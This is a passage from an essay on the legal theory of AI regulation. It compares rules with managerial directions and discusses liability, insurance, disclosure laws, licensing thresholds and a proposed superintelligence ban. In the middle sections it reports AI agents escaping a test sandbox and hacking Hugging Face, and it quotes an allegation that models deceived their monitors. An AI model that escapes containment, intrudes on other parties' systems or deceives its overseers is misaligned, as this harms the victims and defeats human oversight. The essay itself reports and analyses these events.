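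Whether a duty limits conduct or assigns a task is the hardest of the six to judge, because every statute has a purpose, even a ban on arson. If having a purpose made a law instrumental, every law would be instrumental. A reader can separate the legislators' motive from the content of the duty by covering up the purpose clause. If a developer can still tell from the remaining words what to do, the purpose was only the legislators' reason for passing the law. If the developer has to know the aim and work out what would serve it, the duty is to pursue that aim. Fuller, quoted by Luban, calls the first kind "a baseline for self-directed action".

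The distinction is less clear in borderline cases. Hart's example, "no vehicles in the park", leaves judges to decide what counts as a vehicle, and they will think about what parks are for. But they do this to settle a doubtful case, and most drivers can obey the rule without considering its purpose.

A general rule can require people to act without putting them to work for the state. A developer who must file a report before releasing a model has to do so only because it has chosen to release one, just as a person who chooses to drive must buy insurance. But a law that made every laboratory devote a fifth of its computing power to the government's safety research would be a managerial direction. Even though it would apply to every laboratory and a company could fully comply with it, it would put part of each company to work on the state's project. A tax that raised the same sum would be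 easier to defend, since it would leave the company's staff to their own work.

The opening chapter of Fuller's book helps explain why a duty must have a point at which it is fulfilled. He distinguished a morality of duty, which covers the basic demands of living together, from a morality of aspiration, which concerns excellence. Someone who falls short of excellence has not necessarily done wrong. "Make AI as safe as possible" is an aspiration. As a legal duty, it would leave every developer permanently in breach, since each could always have done more, and officials would then choose whom to pursue. Kolt raises a related worry that AI lawmakers more capable than people might demand precautions against more risks than any human could monitor. A duty that can never be fulfilled is an objective, which also disqualifies it as a general rule. Severity alone does not disqualify a duty, because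 a developer can always obey a ban on release by not releasing.

A court must be able to decide whether someone has broken a general rule. Suppose one statute forbids releasing any model that scores above 20 on a published test, and another forbids releasing any model that the agency considers unsafe. Under the first, a judge can hear experts and decide what the score was, much as judges decide whether a bridge met the building code. Under the second, the judge can decide only whether the agency held that opinion. The second statute therefore fails as a general rule, because the offence depends on an official's disapproval. Vague wording is a less serious fault, because courts can make its meaning more precise in later judgments.

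A rule binds officials, in the most important sense, when they apply it as it stands. If they may depart from it whenever it suits them, it is not a general rule, whatever its other features. Fuller (1965), in *A Reply to Professors Cohen and Dworkin*, borrowed an example from the sociologist Peter Blau's study of a federal agency. A washroom notice limited everyone to one paper towel. Everyone ignored it, including supervisors, but an agent who had quarrelled with his superiors was reprimanded when he took more than one in front of an official. An AI law so strict that every laboratory breaks some part of it would give officials the same hold over any laboratory they disliked. Fuller accepted that prosecutors cannot charge every offence, but he thought a conscientious prosecutor should ask whether a just legislator could openly enact the resulting pattern of enforcement.

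The British jurist A. V. Dicey also wanted officials to answer to the same law in the same courts as everyone else. But that law may itself give officials special privileges, as Geoffrey Marshall observed in a passage that Craig quotes. For example, a statute might ban untested models for everyone except the armed forces. This exemption would leave the duty on private developers as general as before, but it would weaken the argument for that duty, because an untested model may be equally dangerous in a military laboratory.

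### A bad law can pass

The philosopher Joseph Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which serves bad ends as well as good ones. Hart made the same point against Fuller when he remarked that poisoning also has rules for doing it effectively. So a statute that banned all research into AI, or all use of computers, could pass all six questions and still be a bad law.

Fuller found this comparison perverse, because a poisoner picks an efficient tool, while government by law is inefficient, since rulers must give up the power to improvise. The legal philosopher John Finnis, whom Luban quotes, argued that keeping to announced rules "systematically restricts the government's freedom of maneuver", so a tyrant has no reason of his own to do it. Fuller conceded that one could imagine an evil monarch who genuinely respected legality, but only "by stretching the imagination".

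Their reply shows that general rules poorly suit people who want a free hand, but not that any particular rule is good. Raz later moved some way towards Fuller. Double Aspect's *Lost Virtue* (2018) quotes his later conclusion that the rule of law tends to ensure that a government acts with the manifest intention of serving the governed. On either view, a measure's form is separate from its merits. Craig adds that for Raz the rule of law was only one virtue of a legal system, and that it might have to give way where nobody can write clear rules in advance. A measure that fails the six questions may therefore still be justified, but its supporters should defend it as management instead of calling it a rule.

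### One aim in three drafts

Suppose a legislature wants companies to release only safe models. Its lawyers offer three drafts.

- A prohibition: "No one may release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless it has scored below the limit on every test in the Schedule and the results have been public for thirty days."
- A duty of care: "Anyone who releases a model must take reasonable care to prevent it from causing a catastrophe."
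- An agency mandate: "The Agency shall minimise the risk of catastrophe from AI, and may give any developer the directions it considers necessary."

| | Prohibition | Duty of care | Agency mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in advance | Yes | The words are, but judges supply most of the content later | No, since the directions come later |
| Addresses anyone, names nobody | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limits without assigning tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
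| A person can fully meet it | Yes | Doubtful when the harm is catastrophic | No |
| A court decides by the text | Yes | Yes, with little help from the text | No |
| Binds the officials | Yes | Yes | No |

The prohibition scores best, as long as any competent laboratory may run the tests. If only one office can run them and may refuse to, the official who manages its waiting list decides which models reach the public. A more serious problem is that the Schedule will go out of date. A model may pass every listed test and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought of when the legislature voted.

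Lawyers know this as the dispute between rules, which fix in advance what people must do, and standards such as "reasonable care", which leave much of that to a later judgment. The United States Supreme Court faced this choice in two cases about railway crossings. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes ruled that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near must stop and, if necessary, get out to look. Seven years later Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that a train may arrive while the driver is walking back to the car, and the Court returned to asking whether the driver had been reasonably cautious. Cars and trains had hardly changed in those seven years, whereas AI models change far more in a single year.

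Fuller (1975), in *Law as an Instrument of Social Control*, defended fixed rules because they spare people the burden and risk of judging every situation afresh, which is why a court may fine a motorist for driving through a stop sign on an empty road. In 1992 the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards. A rule costs more to write but less to apply, so it makes sense where the same conduct recurs often. Companies release few frontier models each year and no two are quite alike, which on Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard. But courts supply much of a standard's content after the event, and a catastrophe may leave no court to do so.

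The legislature can keep the prohibition and make the Schedule easier to change. It might let the agency add or remove tests by general regulation, with six months' notice and a right to challenge the change in court, and have tests expire on a set date. A newly discovered danger would then remain lawful for up to six months. A legislature unwilling to accept that delay could add the duty of care as a backstop. California's legislature relied on such a duty in Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

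The duty of care is a general rule, not a managerial direction. Judges have developed it case by case over centuries, which is how Hayek thought rules of just conduct usually grew. Judges can also draw on custom. Fuller cites the American commercial code, under which a trade practice can count as law once people follow it regularly enough to justify expecting others to do the same. So far, developers of frontier models have few settled practices for a judge to rely on. Courts also set precedents only after an accident, and this statute is meant to prevent the accident that would lead to one.

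Catastrophic harm creates a further problem for the duty of care, because there may be no point at which a careful person can stop taking precautions. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. For ordinary accidents, people can use this formula to work out when they have done enough. But if extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, as estimated earlier, a $10 million precaution is compulsory even if it cuts the risk by only one in a billion, and developers could keep finding such precautions indefinitely. The legislature could restore a stopping point by declaring that a developer who passes the tests in the Schedule has taken reasonable care, but the duty would then add little to the prohibition.

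Without that repair, developers would have to guess what a judge or regulator will later think adequate. Luban tells of a philosophy professor whose students parodied his teaching. In the parody, he demands that students guess which number between 1 and 500 he is thinking of, and scolds whoever guesses wrong. An open standard begins to resemble this when officials already have an answer in mind but have not published it.

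The agency mandate fails all six questions because of its second half. The first half instructs an agency about its own goals. Hayek called this kind of instruction a *thesis*, a rule for running an organisation, and every government needs some. The second half lets the agency give any developer whatever directions it considers necessary, which brings the companies into that organisation. Good procedure would reduce this problem but not remove it. *An Administrative Jurisprudence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, sets out five principles for agencies: authorisation, notice, justification, coherence and procedural fairness. An agency could follow all five and still order a company to move forty engineers to another project.

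If the legislature removed the power to give directions and had the agency administer the prohibition instead, the aim of minimising risk would guide how the agency spent its staff's time but would no longer determine what a developer may do. The agency would still propose new tests for the Schedule, however, and Fuller warned that anyone who makes or enforces rules faces "a constant temptation to cheat on the system". An official who wanted to stop one company could write a test that only its model would fail. Courts would therefore have to ask the same questions about each amendment as about the original Act.

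## Liability, insurance and disclosure: the instruments that fit most easily

Tort law is the branch of private law that lets people who suffer a wrongful injury sue whoever caused it. Everyone owes a duty to the people they might injure, chooses how to meet it, and answers to a court afterwards if they fail. This requires no Schedule of tests, no agency to keep one up to date, and no official to tell a company beforehand which engineers to hire or what they should study. Hayek counted private law as *nomos*, and the Canadian legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib argued in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995) that it has no purpose beyond doing justice between the two parties in court.

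Many economists disagree with Weinrib. Since Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), they have treated tort law as having an objective, which is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The disagreement hardly matters for ordinary accidents, because a driver can obey the law without taking a side. It matters more for AI, because existing tort law deters catastrophes badly and the proposals for improving it deliberately use lawsuits to change how companies behave.

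### A harm larger than the company

In his Hyperdimensional essay, Ball imagines someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. He puts the company's value at $800 billion, so it would be insolvent long before it had paid the victims in full. If the chance of such an attack is 1 per cent, the expected loss to society is $50 billion. The company's owners can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is only $8 billion.

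A precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to $50 billion to society, but only up to $8 billion to the owners. They gain from a precaution only if it costs less than 16 cents for each dollar of expected damage it prevents. This fraction stays the same whatever the probability of the harm, but it shrinks as the harm grows. If extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, the estimate used earlier, the fraction is a thousandth of 1 per cent. Many executives would spend more than the law gives them reason to, because they also value their reputations and their lives.

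Liability is also hard to prove. Victims usually have to show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's conduct, but most of the evidence is on the developer's servers, and the attacker may have used several companies' models, some of them free to download. Even if they can show this, a court may decide that the attacker's crime relieves the developer of responsibility.

Detecting an AI attack and tracing its source can depend on the victim. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and shut it down. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*,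 OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. A hospital or a town council might never have found out whose agents had attacked it.

The worst catastrophes would leave no plaintiff and perhaps no court. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. He still wants liability to be the main means of governing frontier AI, and has proposed changes to make it suitable for that role.

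### Strict liability and damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two gaps in American law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, only within narrow limits. He would close the first gap with strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are a neighbour hit by rubble from blasting and one bitten by a pet tiger.

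Under strict liability, developers do not have to guess how much care the law requires. They decide when to stop adding precautions by comparing the cost of the next one with the damages it would save them. Their duty is to pay for the harm they cause, and they can always meet it if they have enough money.

When a company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, strict liability can lead it to take less care than a negligence rule would. The economist Steven Shavell explained why in 1986. Suppose a $6 billion precaution would halve the 1 per cent risk of Ball's attack. Society would gain $25 billion. Under strict liability, the company's expected loss would fall from $8 billion to $4 billion, which is less than the precaution costs, so the company would not take it. Under negligence, if courts treated the precaution as reasonable care, a company that took it would owe nothing even if the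 attack happened. It would save the full $8 billion, so it would take the precaution. This advantage depends on judges knowing what reasonable care is, which is hardest with a new technology.

To close the second gap, Weil would add the missing liability to awards for smaller accidents, which companies can afford to pay. Suppose one of a company's practices carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $5 trillion attack. The expected damage is $500 million, of which the company would bear $80 million. Suppose the same practice also carries a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss that does $10 million of damage. If courts added $4.2 billion to the award for the near miss, the company would expect to pay another $420 million, which equals the shortfall. It would then have reason to take full care, and the court would collect the money while the company could still pay.

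A company could also respond by preventing only the near misses. If it cut their probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 but left the risk of catastrophe unchanged, it would save $378 million and the world would be hardly any safer. Weil concedes this problem and proposes tying the extra damages to how closely the smaller harm tracks the larger one, so that a company gains most from precautions that reduce both.

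A court would have to estimate the size and probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, and its statistical connection with an accident that did. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the extra award would be $420 million instead of $4.2 billion, and no evidence could show which figure was right. The parties could hardly predict the outcome, so this would be poor law by Hayek's measure of certainty.

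American constitutional law is another barrier. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy due process, and the award in the example is 420 times the compensation. A legislature could meet part of the objection by publishing a table of surcharges for defined kinds of incident. The sums would be arbitrary, but every developer would know them in advance and no jury would have to estimate the odds of extinction. The surcharge would in effect be a fine. That should trouble Weinrib, since a fine has little to do with justice between the two parties, but the surcharge would still be a general rule.

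### When the insurer or the state becomes a manager

A fine collected after a near miss cannot help prevent a catastrophe that comes first. Weil's remaining proposal, which he outlined in a February 2026 talk listed by Harvard College (2026), would require developers to buy more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. The insurer would risk its own money, so it would charge reckless developers more before any harm occurred.

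Insurance can increase the money available to cover damage, but only up to a limit. The broker Aon estimates that the world's reinsurers held about $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024, a seventh of the damage in Ball's example. Insurers also base their prices on past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. A developer's premium might therefore reflect little more than the insurer's unease about the risk.

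Insurers have long told their customers how to behave. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, employed engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. A factory owner who disliked their advice could go to another insurer or do without cover. If the law makes cover compulsory and only one insurer sells it, that insurer can close a business by refusing to cover it. Its engineers can then decide which AI models a company builds, as a licensing office could, but with no duty to publish criteria or hear appeals. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) makes a similar criticism of plans for private verification of AI systems, which he thinks would not replace state oversight but "reorganize it around a new set of intermediaries".

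Compulsory insurance can remain a general rule if the statute fixes the amount of cover and lets a developer choose among insurers or deposit the money instead. Scaling the amount to a model's capability is riskier, because the requirement would no longer be a general rule if the amount depended on an official's opinion of how dangerous the model seems. A published table linking test scores to sums insured would avoid this problem.

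The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined insurance with a limit on liability for nuclear power in the United States. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the country's reactor operators pay up to about $166 million per reactor towards the excess, regardless of who was at fault. With about 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and the Act commits Congress to consider what further relief the victims need. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

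The pool gives each operator a reason to care about its neighbours' safety, and because a formula sets the sums, no official has to judge who deserves to pay. But the pool suits an industry with many reactors and accidents of limited size. Five AI developers paying $166 million each would raise $830 million. To cover the attack in Ball's example, each would owe $1 trillion, more than the company in that example is worth.

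A cap also makes the original problem worse. A company that could lose at most $16 billion from a $5 trillion catastrophe would bear about a third of 1 per cent of the harm, instead of 16 per cent. Congress never relied on liability alone to make reactors safe, and federal inspectors work at every plant. A government that promises to pay above a cap could lose money through each company's decisions, so it will want a say in them. It can still govern by general rules if it charges every developer by the same published formula and lets courts settle the claims. But officials who can raise one company's price or withdraw its cover to make it change a project are managing that company.

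### What developers must publish and report

Courts and insurers need evidence held by AI developers, and most recent AI legislation tries to get developers to disclose it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency-based frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and defends that approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

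| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the European Commission |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Every provider of a covered model |
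| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. According to the National Law Review, the framework must cover the security of unreleased models and the company's own use of them. Large developers must review the framework every year, publish any material change within 30 days, and send the state a summary every three months of the risks from using their models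 internally. Developers report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which McGuireWoods (2025) says will publish anonymised totals from 2027. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the penalty for one violation cannot exceed 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

The attack on Hugging Face was the first prominent test of SB 53, and OpenAI did not have to report it. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but not if the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability at the time, and nobody was hurt. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack, and a state official told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet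 the threshold". The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

The official was right to apply the threshold as written. Anyone who wants officials bound by rules has to accept that they will sometimes take no action on an alarming event because the legislature did not foresee it. The remedy is to amend the text. Even OpenAI asked for a stronger law, as *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August. The omission was still serious. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 was meant to give legislators this sort of information.

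Attorney General Rob Bonta, meanwhile, relied on older law. He opened an investigation in August (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition law, which lets plaintiffs sue over breaches of other statutes, and its public nuisance law, which protects the public from dangers to health and safety. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes Bonta's allegation that the company trained and tested dangerous models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

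Every lawsuit names a defendant, so naming OpenAI does not by itself mean the state is managing the company. That objection would have force if the state ignored the same conduct at other companies, such as Anthropic and Meta, which have also disclosed cases in which their agents entered other organisations' systems. Whether the state is managing OpenAI depends more on the order Bonta obtains. An order to keep hacking tests off the public internet would enforce a duty that any laboratory might owe, but if the judge appointed a monitor to approve each experiment, the court would have taken over part of the company's management.

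New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California on most points. Governor Kathy Hochul complained when she signed the first version that it lacked "adequate specificity", and she signed amendments on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, so the state has not yet enforced it. It differs from California's law mainly by creating an office in the Department of Financial Services with what Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". The office could fix a gap like California's within months, but it could also add duties year after year without a vote in the legislature. It would still be governing by general rules as long as it acts through published regulations that apply to every large developer.

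The EU goes further towards management. Its AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk", the most powerful general-purpose models, to test them, secure them, report serious incidents, and assess and mitigate the risks they pose to the Union. The last duty has no stated end point. A voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap by having each provider define in advance which risks it will accept. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the Commission can also designate individual models below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. If the Commission has a serious and substantiated concern about a model, it can ask the provider to take particular measures or withdraw the model, and can fine a provider that does not comply. Such a request comes close to a managerial direction, though EU courts can review the fine.

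By early December 2026 the Commission had held its power to fine these providers for only four months. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable in Europe but that future ones may not be. One possible gap is that the Act regulates models on the European market. The attack involved both a released and an unreleased model, but the next might involve only unreleased ones.

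### Is following one's own plan a rule?

California and New York both require large developers to follow the frameworks they write and publish. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, treats a developer's failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" the same as a failure to report an incident.

"Keep your published promises" is a general rule. It applies to any large developer, a company can fully comply with it, and a judge can compare the company's promises with what it did. The state does not choose the promises. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

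But companies must make a plan, and the plan must address the state's concern rather than their own. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who studied similar laws on food and chemical safety, called this method "management-based regulation" in a 2003 article subtitled "Prescribing Private Management to Achieve Public Goals". *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes California's approach in nearly the same terms, saying that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, and that government bodies check their claims.

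As SB 53 stands, the duty is closer to a rule, because officials cannot reject a framework for promising too little. But the rule guards more against deceit than against danger. A company can comply easily by promising little, and if it has promised too much, it can publish a weaker version with its reasons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found in an index cited by KQED that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. Checking is also weak, because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out, enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

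Legislators could strengthen the duty and keep it a rule by writing a minimum standard into the statute, such as a test score above which no framework may permit release. If they instead let an agency reject any framework it found inadequate, companies would redraft until they guessed what the agency wanted. Each approved plan would then be an official's direction to one company, even though the company wrote it.

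## Licences, thresholds and bans: rules that act before any harm

A drunk driver commits an offence even if he hurts nobody. Similarly, if the law requires approval before an AI model is released, a developer who releases one without approval breaks the law even if the model proves harmless. Liability applies only after an injury, and disclosure rules let the company decide whether to release a model. Licences and bans take that decision away from the company before any harm has occurred, so they need a stronger justification.

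### When the law may forbid a risk

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) is useful here because he allowed the state so little power. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he defended a state that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. In the fourth chapter he asks why even this state should forbid harmful acts instead of allowing them and making people pay for the damage.

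Nozick objected to letting people injure others as long as they pay compensation, partly because of the fear this would cause. If the law let anyone break a stranger's arm for a fair price, everyone would live in fear, and those whose arms were never broken would receive nothing for it. He also objected that compensation that leaves the victim no worse off gives the whole gain to the person who did the injury, who might have had to pay much more if they had needed to ask first. No payment can fully compensate for some injuries, and Nozick pointed out that a rule allowing these on condition of full compensation would in effect forbid them.

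He had more trouble with acts that only might do harm. He admitted that a theory of natural rights provides no threshold of probability below which imposing a risk of injury stops being wrong. He considered three policies. The state could punish the risky act outright, allow it if the actor compensates whoever gets hurt, or allow it if the actor pays everyone exposed to the risk, hurt or not.

After extinction, no one would be left to compensate. Paying everyone in advance for the risk is conceivable. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction is worth $10 a year to each person, or $80 billion worldwide. But unless all eight billion people agreed, this would be a forced sale at a price the buyer had chosen. The remaining option is to punish the risky act itself. Nozick also thought the state could forbid a risky act to people who had neither the money nor the insurance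 to cover the harm, even though it would then punish some who had hurt no one. An AI developer worth $800 billion that might cause $5 trillion of damage is in that position.

Nozick held that if the state forbids someone an ordinary and important activity because it might endanger others, the people who gain security must compensate that person for the disadvantage. Someone with epilepsy who may not drive should get help with taxi fares, for example, but nobody owes compensation to a man who may not play Russian roulette on his neighbours. Training a frontier model is hardly an ordinary activity, so on this principle a narrow ban would require little compensation. A ban broad enough to take AI tools away from doctors and programmers might require a lot.

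Nozick's argument does not supply a threshold. If the risk of irreparable harm were enough to justify a ban, it would justify banning cars, because any journey might kill somebody and death cannot be compensated. Catastrophic risk is different because of its scale, because no one can learn from the first failure, and because small permitted risks add up across many actors. These are strong reasons to act in advance, but they leave open where the threshold should be and who should set it.

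### Licences that officials must grant and licences they may refuse

In most countries, anyone old enough who passes the driving test gets a licence, even if the examiner thinks they have no good reason to drive. American lawyers call this kind of permit "shall-issue", a term from gun law. An official can refuse a "may-issue" permit even to someone who meets every published condition. Until 2022, New York gave permits to carry a handgun only to people who showed "proper cause", which the courts took to mean a special need. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement that year and counted 43 states that already used shall-issue rules.

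A shall-issue licence is a general rule with a checking procedure attached. It treats every applicant alike, and a rejected applicant can ask a court whether they met the conditions. A may-issue licence is only partly a general rule. Nobody may act without a licence, but what a particular person may do depends on an official's opinion of that person or project. For someone who wants to keep a regime rule-based, the main danger of licensing is that an official who can refuse an application can also bargain over it. The official may let a company know that its application would go better if it dropped one line of research.

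A shall-issue licence can become discretionary without anyone amending the statute. In 1963 the civil rights leader Fred Shuttlesworth led a march in Birmingham, Alabama, without a parade permit. The city's ordinance required officials to grant one unless "the public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience" required refusal. This looked like a shall-issue rule, but an official could use those words to justify almost any refusal, and the commissioner in charge had threatened jail when asked for a permit. When the Supreme Court overturned Shuttlesworth's conviction in 1969, it said that such permits need "narrow, objective, and definite standards".

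Drug licensing is ambiguous in the same way, though for better reasons. The American statute directs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug unless it finds one of the listed grounds for refusal, but one of those grounds is that the tests fail to show the drug is safe. Nearly every drug has side effects, so officials have to decide how much harm a drug's benefits justify. An AI statute that granted a licence to any developer who "demonstrates adequate control" over its model would leave even more to officials, because no test of control is as widely agreed on as the clinical trial is in medicine.

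### Compute, capability and size

A licensing law also has to specify who needs a licence. The criterion could be how much computation a developer uses, what its models can do, or how large the company is.

Computation is the easiest to count. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, which the company can calculate before it switches them on. Under the laws compared earlier, duties begin at 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and at 10²⁶ in California and New York. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10²⁶, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

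The laws differ over who may change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act, which stands unless the Parliament or the Council objects. In California, a state department recommends updates each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. A 2025 Senate bill, which has not become law, sets an initial threshold of 10²⁶ and fines of at least $1 million a day. According to Congress Docket's summary, officials could redefine the systems the bill covers, but only by a rule that Congress approves. Requiring a legislature's approval is slower, but it prevents an agency from extending its own reach.

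The threshold will need changing, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2024 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ by September 2026, which is below even the European threshold. One prominent model has already fallen below that threshold. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, matched leading American models on many tests but took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That figure comes from the usual rule of thumb of six operations for each active parameter and each fragment of training text, or 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion.

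Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, so more companies cross any fixed threshold with models that nobody considers dangerous any longer. The same threshold can still miss new risks. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer on each question, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Progress may be speeding up too. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research.

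A capability trigger avoids these problems by measuring the abilities the law is meant to control, but a model has no single score. If a model completes a hacking task in 2 per cent of attempts, testers who allow one attempt will almost certainly record a failure, while testers who allow a hundred have an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. The result also depends on which tools they give the model and how skilled they are at drawing out its abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but could no longer rule it out. A judge will also struggle to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold if the people who built and tested it cannot tell.

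This kind of uncertainty hurts the developer most before training. The developer can calculate in advance how many operations training will use, but it learns what the model can do only after it has spent the money. Hayek measured legal certainty by the disputes that never reach a court, and a rule triggered by capability alone would send many disputes to court.

Lawmakers can limit the damage by using both triggers in sequence. Developers who use more than a set amount of computation would have to run the tests, and what they may do next would depend on a published score, with the number of attempts and the permitted tools fixed beforehand. Experts would use their judgment when writing the test, which would be the same for every developer. The weakness is that a small but dangerous model would never be tested.

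Company size is the crudest trigger and in some ways the most durable. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers by their total spending on AI research. They argued that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves, including how it guards and uses its unreleased models, and that start-ups should be able to experiment. Spending passes the check that the German cattle clause failed, because money buys the chips and staff that make models powerful. Revenue, which California and New York use, does less well. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling anything, so a revenue test would have exempted it from the fullest duties. A spending test would have covered it, but might still not have covered DeepSeek.

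### Why a ban can be more rule-like than a review

Suppose a hundred laboratories want to try a new training method. If the legislature bans the method, none of them can use it. If the legislature instead requires approval from a review board, and the board refuses one application in five, eighty can go ahead. The review restricts fewer laboratories, and most people would call it the more liberal policy.

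In form, though, the ban is closer to civil association than the review is. It applies the same rule to a hundred laboratories, does not require them to disclose their plans, and leaves them free to do anything else. Under the review, all hundred must explain their plans to the board, and the eighty that succeed will have learned what sort of research the board likes. Over the years, their projects may come to resemble what officials would have chosen. This comparison follows from Oakeshott's view that the two ideas of the state differ in kind rather than degree, but it is easy to misuse. A ban on a useful method may do far more damage than a fussy board, and its form will not make up for that. Legislators have a good reason to prefer a ban only when the forbidden act is dangerous in nearly every case and the law can define it clearly.

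### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious American attempt at such a ban in September 2026. It has not become law. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence. The term covers any AI that outperforms people in "most domains or tasks", and any AI that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

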